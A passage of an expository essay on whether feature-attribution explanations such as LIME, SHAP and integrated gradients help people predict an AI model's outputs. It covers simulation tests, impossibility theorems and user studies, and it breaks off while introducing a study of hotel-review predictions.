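# Whether feature-attribution explanations let people predict what an AI system will do

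## What feature attributions are, and what it means to predict a model

A feature attribution explains an AI system's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Attributions are among the most common explanations in explainable AI, a research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers hope that people who see which parts of an input mattered will learn how the system decides. They can test this fairly directly by asking people to predict the system's output for an input whose output they have not seen.

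In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns an input into an output. A computer fits the procedure to examples, instead of a programmer writing out the steps. The input can be a photograph, a sentence or a row in a table, and its parts (pixels, words or columns) are called features. The output can be a category, such as "spam", or a number.

For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and lend when the estimate is 60% or higher. The average estimate for past applicants is 70%, but one new applicant gets 42% and is refused. If the model uses three features, an attribution for that refusal could give income +6 points, existing debt −25, and five months in the current job −9. Adding these scores to the average of 70 gives 42. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, both present one output as a sum of feature effects,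 according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025). For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

The applicant can now see that debt counted most against her. To predict the model, she would have to work out what it would output if she paid off half of that debt, or what it would output for her brother, who owes the same amount and has held his job for ten years.

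Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as their example of local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision. Global interpretability means knowing which patterns hold in general, and they suggest that it matters more to someone who is doing science or looking for bias. A linear model's list of weights is a global account, because the model multiplies each feature by the same weight for every applicant and adds up the results. A feature attribution is local, so each applicant gets their own set of scores. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found that feature-based explanations were the most frequent type, and that most of those were local. Anyone who predicts a model's outputs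 from attributions has to use explanations of a few outputs to infer others that nobody has explained.

### Why researchers test understanding by prediction

Understanding is hard to observe, and people judge their own understanding poorly. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they systematically overestimated how well they understood the objects. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, where they argue for treating understanding as a set of abilities, which an experimenter can test. They also find support in several philosophical accounts that tie understanding to abilities such as drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases or saying what would have happened under other conditions.

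Prediction also matters in practice. When an auditor certifies a hiring system as fair, the certification covers outputs the system has not yet produced. Speith and colleagues point out that the auditor therefore needs to predict, reliably and overall, that the system will stay fair. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, argue that prediction is a minimal requirement, because explanations that cannot help people predict a system in a controlled task, where people have no other information to use, are unlikely to improve decisions outside the laboratory.

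People can learn what a system tends to do by watching its inputs and outputs, without following its arithmetic. This weakens an old worry that predicting a model's outputs is too hard a test. Rong and colleagues report that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued it is a reasonable measure only for models simple enough for a person to grasp. A single output of a neural network can take millions of multiplications, which nobody can trace. Some researchers have turned to easier tests, such as asking which features the model uses at all, or whether raising one feature would push the output up or down.

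### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The usual prediction tests go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 proposal. They complained that evaluations of interpretability at the time rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives by how much human effort they require. Researchers can give experts the real task (doctors making diagnoses, for example), give ordinary people a simplified task, or leave people out and compute a formal score as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Simulation tests are of the second kind.

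In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, the person also sees the output and must work out what to change in the input to get a different output. For the refused applicant, this means working out what would have to change for the bank to lend. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording also allowed related variants.

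In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) altered both tests. In forward simulation as originally worded, many explanations give away the output people are asked to predict. Hase and Bansal showed people each LIME explanation together with the output it predicted, for instance, so anyone who saw one for a test input could read off the answer. They therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations. Participants correctly predicted about 63% of a model's outputs on movie reviews, and 71% on records of people's incomes, before they saw any explanation. Without this baseline, researchers would have credited the explanations with all of that accuracy. To control for guessing, Hase and Bansal also required a prediction for every input and balanced the test inputs between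 ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. Otherwise, people could have scored well by giving the true answer.

In counterfactual simulation, people were originally asked to invent a change to the input. In a revised version, participants saw an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an input that had already been changed. For example, they might predict whether a bank would lend or refuse if the applicant's debt were halved and everything else stayed the same. Later researchers have mostly used the term to mean this revised version.

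*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the comparison a compact notation. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ the model's output for it, $x_{\text{cf}}$ the changed input and $e$ the explanation of $y$. A predictor $P$ guesses the model's output for the changed input without the explanation, and then again with it:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{cf}}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{cf}}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

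Simulation accuracy is the share of guesses that match the model's outputs. If $P$ guesses the output correctly for 60 of 100 changed inputs without explanations and for 66 with them, the explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same before-and-after design to explanations that language models write about themselves.

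Studies differ in how they treat explanations that have no clear bearing on the new input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked annotators whether an explanation implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" The explanation indicated that one settles such questions by comparing lifespans, but it gave neither animal's lifespan, and annotators disagreed about whether it implied an answer. Under the strict rule the paper settled on, annotators judge whether the explanation logically entails an output, and the precision score excludes every case where it does not. Hase and Bansal's forced predictions include those cases. This choice can change the verdict on an explanation, because one that bears on very few inputs may score very well when the others are excluded. The 2023 paper reports a separate measure of generality alongside its precision score.

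### One ability among several

Speith and colleagues sort the abilities that make up understanding into six groups. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, including a woman named April.

| Ability | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | The hiring manager can read the output: April ranks tenth |
| Assessing | April can judge whether a protected attribute led to her rejection |
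| Predicting | A job consultant can foresee that the system will rank April favourably |
| Intervening | April can tailor her application to rise in the ranking, or a developer can change the system |
| Explaining | Someone can name the features behind a ranking and describe how they interact |
| Designing | A developer can specify the parts of such a system and how they fit together |

The groups are ordered roughly from less to more demanding, with exceptions. Speith and colleagues think that methods that highlight relevant features, such as LIME, may help the consultant make predictions. This is a reasonable guess that experiments can test.

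People can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about why it produces them. Baer and colleagues had people predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes, with a heatmap over each curve meant to mark the part that mattered, and afterwards asked them what pattern the AI used. Among those whose heatmaps were fully correct, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Of those 23, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other eleven may have known more than they could write down, because abstract shapes are hard to put into words. People who named the right pattern usually predicted well, though. Of the 14 who did so with fully correct heatmaps, 12 reached 80%.

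*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a permissive version of the abilities account, in which a person understands something if and only if they have at least one of the relevant abilities. Taken literally, a hiring manager who can read a ranking but do nothing else with it would count as understanding it. Baer and colleagues are more careful, treating successful prediction as evidence of understanding and granting that no single ability captures understanding in full.

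Demonstrated understanding is understanding that a person shows by succeeding at a task such as prediction. Felt understanding is the person's own rating of how well they understand the model. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with a statement like "I understand this decision algorithm". The distinction matters because Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to raise felt understanding, while their effect on demonstrated understanding is mixed.

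### Predicting, deciding and trusting

People who can predict a model do not necessarily make better decisions with its help, and trusting the model is different from both. Researchers measure decisions by how often the person gets the right answer. They measure trust by asking people about it, or by counting how often people go along with the model, including when it is wrong. Results on these outcomes often conflict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) repeats Rong and colleagues' claim that much of the inconsistency comes from differences in how studies evaluate explanations.

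*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed that people can be better at predicting a model without making better decisions with it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same model outputs, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting its outputs. They followed its advice no more closely than the others, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Too much information seems to have caused this, because the difference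 essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Visible weights are a global explanation of a very simple model, so these findings may not apply to feature attributions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured all three outcomes with the same materials. A simulated AI judged from photographs of plates of food whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It explained its decisions with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. One group of participants predicted the AI's decisions and got 64% right with either kind of explanation. A different group made the decisions themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the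 similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. Yet 65% of this second group said they trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that prediction is a minimal requirement, since there was a 15-point gap in catching errors despite a tie on the prediction task. Prediction tests still have some value. A person deciding about a plate of food draws on what they know about food, and may answer correctly with little help from the AI or its explanation. A well-controlled prediction test comes closer to isolating what the person has learned about the model.

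What a person should know before acting on a model's output is partly a moral question. Speith and colleagues suggest that if a company wants to hold its hiring manager accountable for judging applicants by a system's ranking, the manager may need to understand how the system uses information about the applicants. This is an instance of what philosophers call the epistemic condition, which requires a morally responsible agent to know, or be in a position to know, what they are doing and its likely consequences. Can people who see attribution scores for some outputs predict what the model will do with other inputs? And do the scores give someone who acts on an output the knowledge they need to be morally responsible for the act?

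## How attribution scores are computed and what they imply about other inputs

How well people can predict a model's outputs from attribution scores depends partly on what the scores imply about other inputs. Because of how several of the most popular methods compute their scores, two models can give the same output and the same scores for one input but different outputs for the next. Someone who sees only those scores cannot tell which model produced them.

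### LIME

LIME runs a model on altered copies of one input and summarizes the results with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The software first describes the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random parts removed and runs the model on each one. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs, choosing the weights that minimize

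$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $z'$ lists the parts of $x$ that $z$ still has, and $D$ is the distance between $z$ and $x$. Copies closer to $x$ count for more, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. LIME keeps only a few features so that people can read the result, and the weights of those features are the attribution scores.

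Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. They found that for one message it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Anyone who sees LIME's scores for the message can predict that deleting "Posting" would lower the estimated probability of "Atheism". LIME suits this kind of prediction because it fits its scores to the classifier's outputs for copies of the message with words deleted. The scores don't measure the effect of words that the message lacks.

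The linear fit can be poor even close to the input if the output bends sharply there. The choice of parts can also hide the feature the model relies on. If a model labels sepia photographs as retro, removing patches will not reveal that the colour was the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing that to users.

### Shapley values

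In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

Take the loan applicant whose estimated chance of repaying was 42%, against an average of 70%. Suppose that software reveals her features to the bank's model one at a time. Before it reveals anything, the estimate is the average. Each new feature moves the estimate, and the last one brings it to 42%. How far a feature moves it can depend on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. With three features there are six orders. For $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

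$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the estimate when the software has revealed only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In every order the movements add up to the same total, so the scores do too:

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

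Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and many others call it completeness. For the applicant, the scores of 6, −25 and −9 sum to −28, which is the output of 42 minus the baseline of 70. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the baseline is necessary. If a model returns 42 for everyone, every feature should score zero because none affects the output, but without a baseline the scores would have to sum to 42.

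Most models cannot run with features missing, so a common solution is to fill the gaps with values from other people's records and average the outputs. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so software often estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

A feature's Shapley value depends on how the model treats the feature and how unusual the person is. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score as $w_i(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the person's distance from the average. So an applicant with an average income scores zero for income, even if earning another $10,000 would add 20 points to her estimate. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, contrast this with LIME's weights, which people can read as rates of change.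 Slightly adjusting a feature with a large SHAP score will not always change the output.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes, starting from a particular input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw saliency maps for an image classifier. Near a given image $x$, they approximated the classifier's score for a category by a linear function:

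$$f(z)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(z-x)$$

They then shaded each pixel by the size of its slope, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Because the maps use absolute values, they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, often a black one) to the actual input:

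$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, a line from 0 to 2 crosses the rising stretch, and $x$ scores 1. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, so integrated gradients are complete in the same sense as Shapley values. But because of the factor in front of the integral, a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel, including any that would change the classifier's answer if turned white.

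Complete methods can still divide the same total differently. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credits the first number with the whole output, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

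### Two models with the same scores

Even when the methods agree, their scores may not determine a model's outputs on other inputs. For example, the models $f=x_1x_2$ and $g=(x_1+x_2)/2$ each take two features that range from 0 to 1. The first works like a logical AND, since it returns 1 only if both features are 1, and the second returns their average. Both models return 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

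The Shapley value of $x_1$ in $f$ is the average change in output from switching on $x_1$, taken over both possible orders of switching on the features. If $x_1$ comes first, the input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the output stays at 0. If it comes second, the input goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and the output rises by 1. The average is 0.5. In $g$, switching on $x_1$ adds 0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 0.5.

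Integrated gradients give the same numbers. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal $\alpha$. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $\alpha$ on this line, and the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 0.5. The slope of $g$ is 0.5 everywhere, so its integral is also 0.5. By symmetry, $x_2$ gets the same scores as $x_1$.

| | $f=x_1x_2$ | $g=(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
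| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Plain gradient at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

A person cannot tell from scores of 0.5 and 0.5 whether switching off $x_2$ will remove all of the output or half of it. Software that computes exact Shapley values has already run the model at (1, 0), which gives the answer, but it then averages that output with the others.

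The plain gradient does separate the two models. Subtracting the slope for $x_2$ from the output of 1 correctly predicts 0 for $f$ and 0.5 for $g$. The gradient fails when both features change at once. For $f$ at (0, 0), it predicts 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, but the true output is 0. It also predicts poorly from other starting points. At (0, 0), both slopes of $f$ are zero, but switching on both features raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient's success at (1, 1) also depends on writing AND as a product. A version of AND that jumps from 0 to 1 once both features pass 0.5 matches $f$ at all four corners, but its slope at (1, 1) is zero.

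Whether LIME's weights distinguish AND from an average depends on the width $\sigma$, a setting of the software. Suppose LIME fits a linear model with an intercept to the outputs of $f$ at the four corners. If all four count equally, both weights are 0.5, the same as for $g$. If (0, 0) counts for almost nothing, because it is farthest from (1, 1), both weights are close to 1, as with the gradient. Reporting the quality of the fit would help, because with equal counting the linear model is exact for $g$, but for $f$ it gives 0.25 at (1, 0), where the true output is 0.

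### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved that the problem extends far beyond toy examples. They assume that the attribution method is complete, meaning that its scores sum to the output minus a baseline, and linear, meaning roughly that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. They also assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as functions made of many straight pieces, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

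The proof constructs models to specification. The construction is easiest to see in a model that adds up one term per feature. In such a model, a feature's SHAP score is the value of its term for this person minus the term's average over everyone. Integrated gradients instead subtract the term's value at the baseline input. Either score fixes only the difference between two values and does not determine the term's values at other inputs.

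Suppose the refused applicant owes $20,000 and her debt has an attribution score of −25. In one model, the debt term rises from −25 to 0 as debt falls to $10,000, so halving her debt would raise her estimate from 42% to 67%, enough for the loan. In another, the term falls to −30 at $10,000, so halving her debt would lower her estimate to 37%. The second model is odd, but a rich class of models includes it. Both debt terms can average zero over past applicants because their values at other debt levels can be adjusted. Both models then give her current application the same output and the same scores.

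Now suppose someone uses the scores to answer yes or no to the question "Would halving her debt raise her estimate?" Whatever rule they follow, they must say yes with the same probability $p$ for both models, since the scores are the same. They are right about the first model with probability $p$ and right about the second with probability $1-p$. Let sensitivity be the rate of correct yes answers that the rule guarantees for every model in the class where the answer is yes, and let specificity be the same for no. Then

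$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A person who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets exactly 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means in the theorem. The theorem limits what a rule can guarantee, not how often it succeeds in practice. The rule "the debt score is negative, so less debt is better" may well be right for nearly every model a bank would use, but the scores alone don't justify relying on it.

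Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing how the output changes around an input, finding a change that would get a person a better output (algorithmic recourse), and checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a patient's ID number.

The theorem shows how little a reader can safely infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. A nonzero slope correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall for a small enough change in the input, but people cannot tell from the slope how small that change must be.

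### What a reader has to know about the model

One reply is that real models are less varied than the theorem allows. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made this precise for data in tables. Start with all the models that the applicant considers possible and that give her 42%. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contain only those that also give her the same scores. Then draw a random sample $S$ of other applicants and list every combination of outputs that each set of models could produce for them. The scores are uninformative if the two lists are always the same, whatever the size of the sample:

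$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S=\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)=1$$

In that case the scores have not ruled out anything about how the model treats the sample.

The result depends on which models she considers possible. If she knows the model is linear and knows the average of each feature, she can get each weight by dividing the feature's score by the difference between her value and the average. The weights and her own output then determine everyone else's output, as long as she is not exactly average on any feature. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an output), SHAP scores are uninformative, but they become informative if she knows a limit on the number of questions in a row. For gradients, she needs limits on both how steep the function can be and how fast its steepness can change.

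This reply therefore works only for people who know that the model is simple, and roughly how simple. Informativeness is also a low standard, since informative scores may rule out very little. Günther and colleagues call it necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation. For trees with at most $K$ questions in a row, the proof uses samples of about $2^K$ people, which is over a million when $K$ is 20. Only experiments can show how close trained models come to the worst case.

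Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016 that many explanations together could give a global picture of a model, and they offered a method for choosing representative examples. In the AND example, a second explanation is enough to tell $f$ from $g$. At (1, 0), the Shapley values are 0 and 0 for $f$, and 0.5 and 0 for $g$. But the outputs there, 0 and 0.5, already distinguish the two functions without any scores. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that where a single SHAP or gradient explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative, compared with seeing the same outputs without explanations. Hase and Bansal used the same comparison when they measured how well people predicted from examples alone.

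The proof assumes that readers rule out a model only when they are certain, but people do so with less certainty. Someone who has seen 50 applicants' debt scores fall steadily as debt rises will expect the next applicant's score to fit the pattern, and will often be right. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of learning to future research.

*InstaSHAP* (2025), by James Enouen and Yan Liu, argues that tests suited to gradients are ill-posed for SHAP, because a SHAP score is meant to measure the height of a feature's contribution, not how sensitive the output is to small changes. This is a fair description of SHAP. In a model that adds up one term per feature, people with the same feature value get the same score for it, so if the applicant's brother owes the same amount, his debt score is also −25. But her score doesn't show what would happen if she paid off half her debt, because that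 depends on the height of the debt curve at a different point.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving every feature its own score fails even for extremely simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups instead. In the AND example, a method that can score pairs could assign the whole output of $f$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly and nothing to either alone, while giving 0.5 to each feature of $g$. Those scores would lead people to predict the right output at (1, 0) for both models. Scoring pairs makes the explanation longer, however, since 30 features form 435 pairs.

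Attributions can also change when a bank retrains its model. If two columns carry nearly the same information, such as monthly and yearly income, equally good models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete (ranking every pair). A computer has checked the core proof. If one model relies more on the first column and another more on the second, a faithful ranking has to reverse between them, so it can't be stable. Averaging scores over many models makes the ranking more stable, but the average may not describe the model that refused the applicant.

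### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether the applicant would get the loan with half the debt, the bank can enter that amount and look at the output. For a broader question, such as whether more income tends to help people like her, it can try a few hundred similar inputs and count how often more income helps. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this simple approach can do better than many complex attribution methods. In the AND example, a single run at (1, 0) gives the model's output there, which cannot be determined from the Shapley values.

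I think this is the strongest practical lesson of the theorems, but it has limits.

The applicant cannot run the bank's model herself. An auditor may not know which questions to ask, and attribution scores can help the auditor choose them. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are a useful rough guide for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong inference does little harm.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that the provider do the checking and attach the results to the explanation. One of their sample cards, for a decision tree trained on German credit records, advises a refused applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The card also states that the advice holds for larger savings as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new job could change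 the decision. For SHAP, they propose showing several explanations, so that people can see how stable the scores are, and stating whether the scores are connected to the output. That connection exists only if the features do not interact strongly, so a model like AND would fail the check.

### Why a score is not a causal claim about the world

An attribution describes how a model responds to its inputs. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The score for sneezing reflects how the output changes when software deletes "sneeze" from the record. Sneezing is a symptom of flu, not a cause, so a drug that only stopped the sneezing would lower the model's estimate without treating the flu.

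Some scores don't even reliably show which inputs the model uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's $v(S)$ as the average output among inputs that share the known values. They also offered a shortcut that fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions generally give different Shapley values when features depend on each other. Suppose $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and the model returns $x_1$. At (1, 1), the original definition gives both features 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the output. The shortcut gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. A reader might infer from the 0.25 that changing $x_2$ alone to 0 would lower the output, but it would not. The shortcut avoids this mistake, but it runs the model on combinations like (1, 0), which never occur in the data and where a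 trained model may behave strangely.

Real-world actions also tend to change several inputs together. Günther and colleagues describe an applicant who needs another $10,000 in her account and plans to save it over two years. By then she will be two years older, and a model that uses age may treat her differently. To predict the output, she has to know how the model responds to all of her features. She also has to know how her plan will change the features other than her savings, and attribution scores contain no information about that. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter changes the input directly and shows people the changed input.

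## Prediction tests with tables and text

Attribution scores for one input often don't determine a model's outputs for other inputs, but people might still learn enough from the scores to predict most of those outputs. Experiments can show whether people do, if participants have no easier way to get the answers right.

### What makes a prediction test fair

Hase and Bansal followed four rules: they explained some cases and asked about others, measured a baseline without explanations, balanced the cases by whether the model was right, and required an answer every time. Many earlier tests had leaked the answer by explaining the same cases they asked about. Hase and Bansal cite three such studies from 2018 and 2019. Hiding the output shown in a LIME explanation doesn't help much, because people can add up the scores. If an applicant's scores in favour of a loan far outweigh the scores against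 it, the model probably approved her.

Attribution scores shown during a test can reveal the output people are asked to predict. In *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), people predicted which of two types of forest an AI would assign to a plot of land. One group trained on ten plots with SHAP scores that showed which type each feature favoured. They predicted 95% of the outputs correctly when they could also see the scores for the test plots, but only 57% when they couldn't. People who had never seen any scores predicted 58% correctly. The trained group could work out the answer by adding up the coloured bars, but they seem to have learned almost nothing about how the AI classifies forests.

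The baseline can come from the same people before they see explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, or from a separate group that sees the same examples without explanations. Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no earlier evaluation had compared examples with explanations to examples without them.

Balancing the cases can change scores a great deal. Hase and Bansal's classifier correctly labelled 81% of unseen movie reviews as positive or negative, so someone who knew nothing about the classifier but could always tell whether a review was positive would predict 81% of its outputs. The same person would have scored only 50% in the forward test, because the classifier mislabelled half of the reviews used there.

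Requiring people to answer matters most for methods like Anchor, which explains an output with a rule. For example, the rule might be that the model almost always classifies reviews containing "bittersweet" as positive. If people could skip all the reviews without that word, Anchor might look excellent despite helping with only a few. Anchor's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, ran a prediction test in 2018 that neither required an answer nor balanced the cases.

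### Movie reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal's experiment was the first to follow all four rules. They tested 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified excerpts from movie reviews, and another used personal records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant worked with one kind of data and one of five explanation methods, and ten came back to try another combination.

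The five methods were LIME, Anchor, Prototype, Decision Boundary and Composite. LIME showed scores for five features. Prototype, a separate network, classified each case by its similarity to a stored example, which it displayed along with some feature scores. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped. Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and the true answers, and predicted the outputs for new cases without looking back at the studied ones. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The model gave half of the altered inputs the same output as the original, so participants could not do well by always answering "no change".

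The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The columns for reviews and incomes combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests combine both kinds of data.

| | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
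| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Of the 20 changes, only LIME's gain on income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype's gain in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

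LIME's true gain on income records could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. On movie reviews, the interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so the experiment can't rule out a ten-point gain there either. LIME helped about 10 points more on tables than on text, but this difference is also uncertain, with a margin of 13 points either way if the two estimates are independent. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation on tables, but the figure they report for tables pools the two tests.

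The intervals are wide because few people took part. After exclusions and repeat visits, there were 39 tests for ten combinations of data and method, or about four people per combination. Everyone who worked with the same kind of data saw the same cases, which made the comparison between methods fairer but meant that each person added less information.

The experiment had no group that went through both rounds without explanations. Participants in the forward test studied the 16 examples twice, so some of their improvement could have come from the second look. The second look probably doesn't account for the 11-point gain with LIME, because people given Composite or Prototype explanations also studied the income records twice and barely improved.

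### Guessing and editing hotel reviews

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues reduced this problem by giving people one test case after every two training cases, and also let them experiment with the model. Their 173 crowd workers, in seven groups of about 25, tried to predict whether a model would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake.

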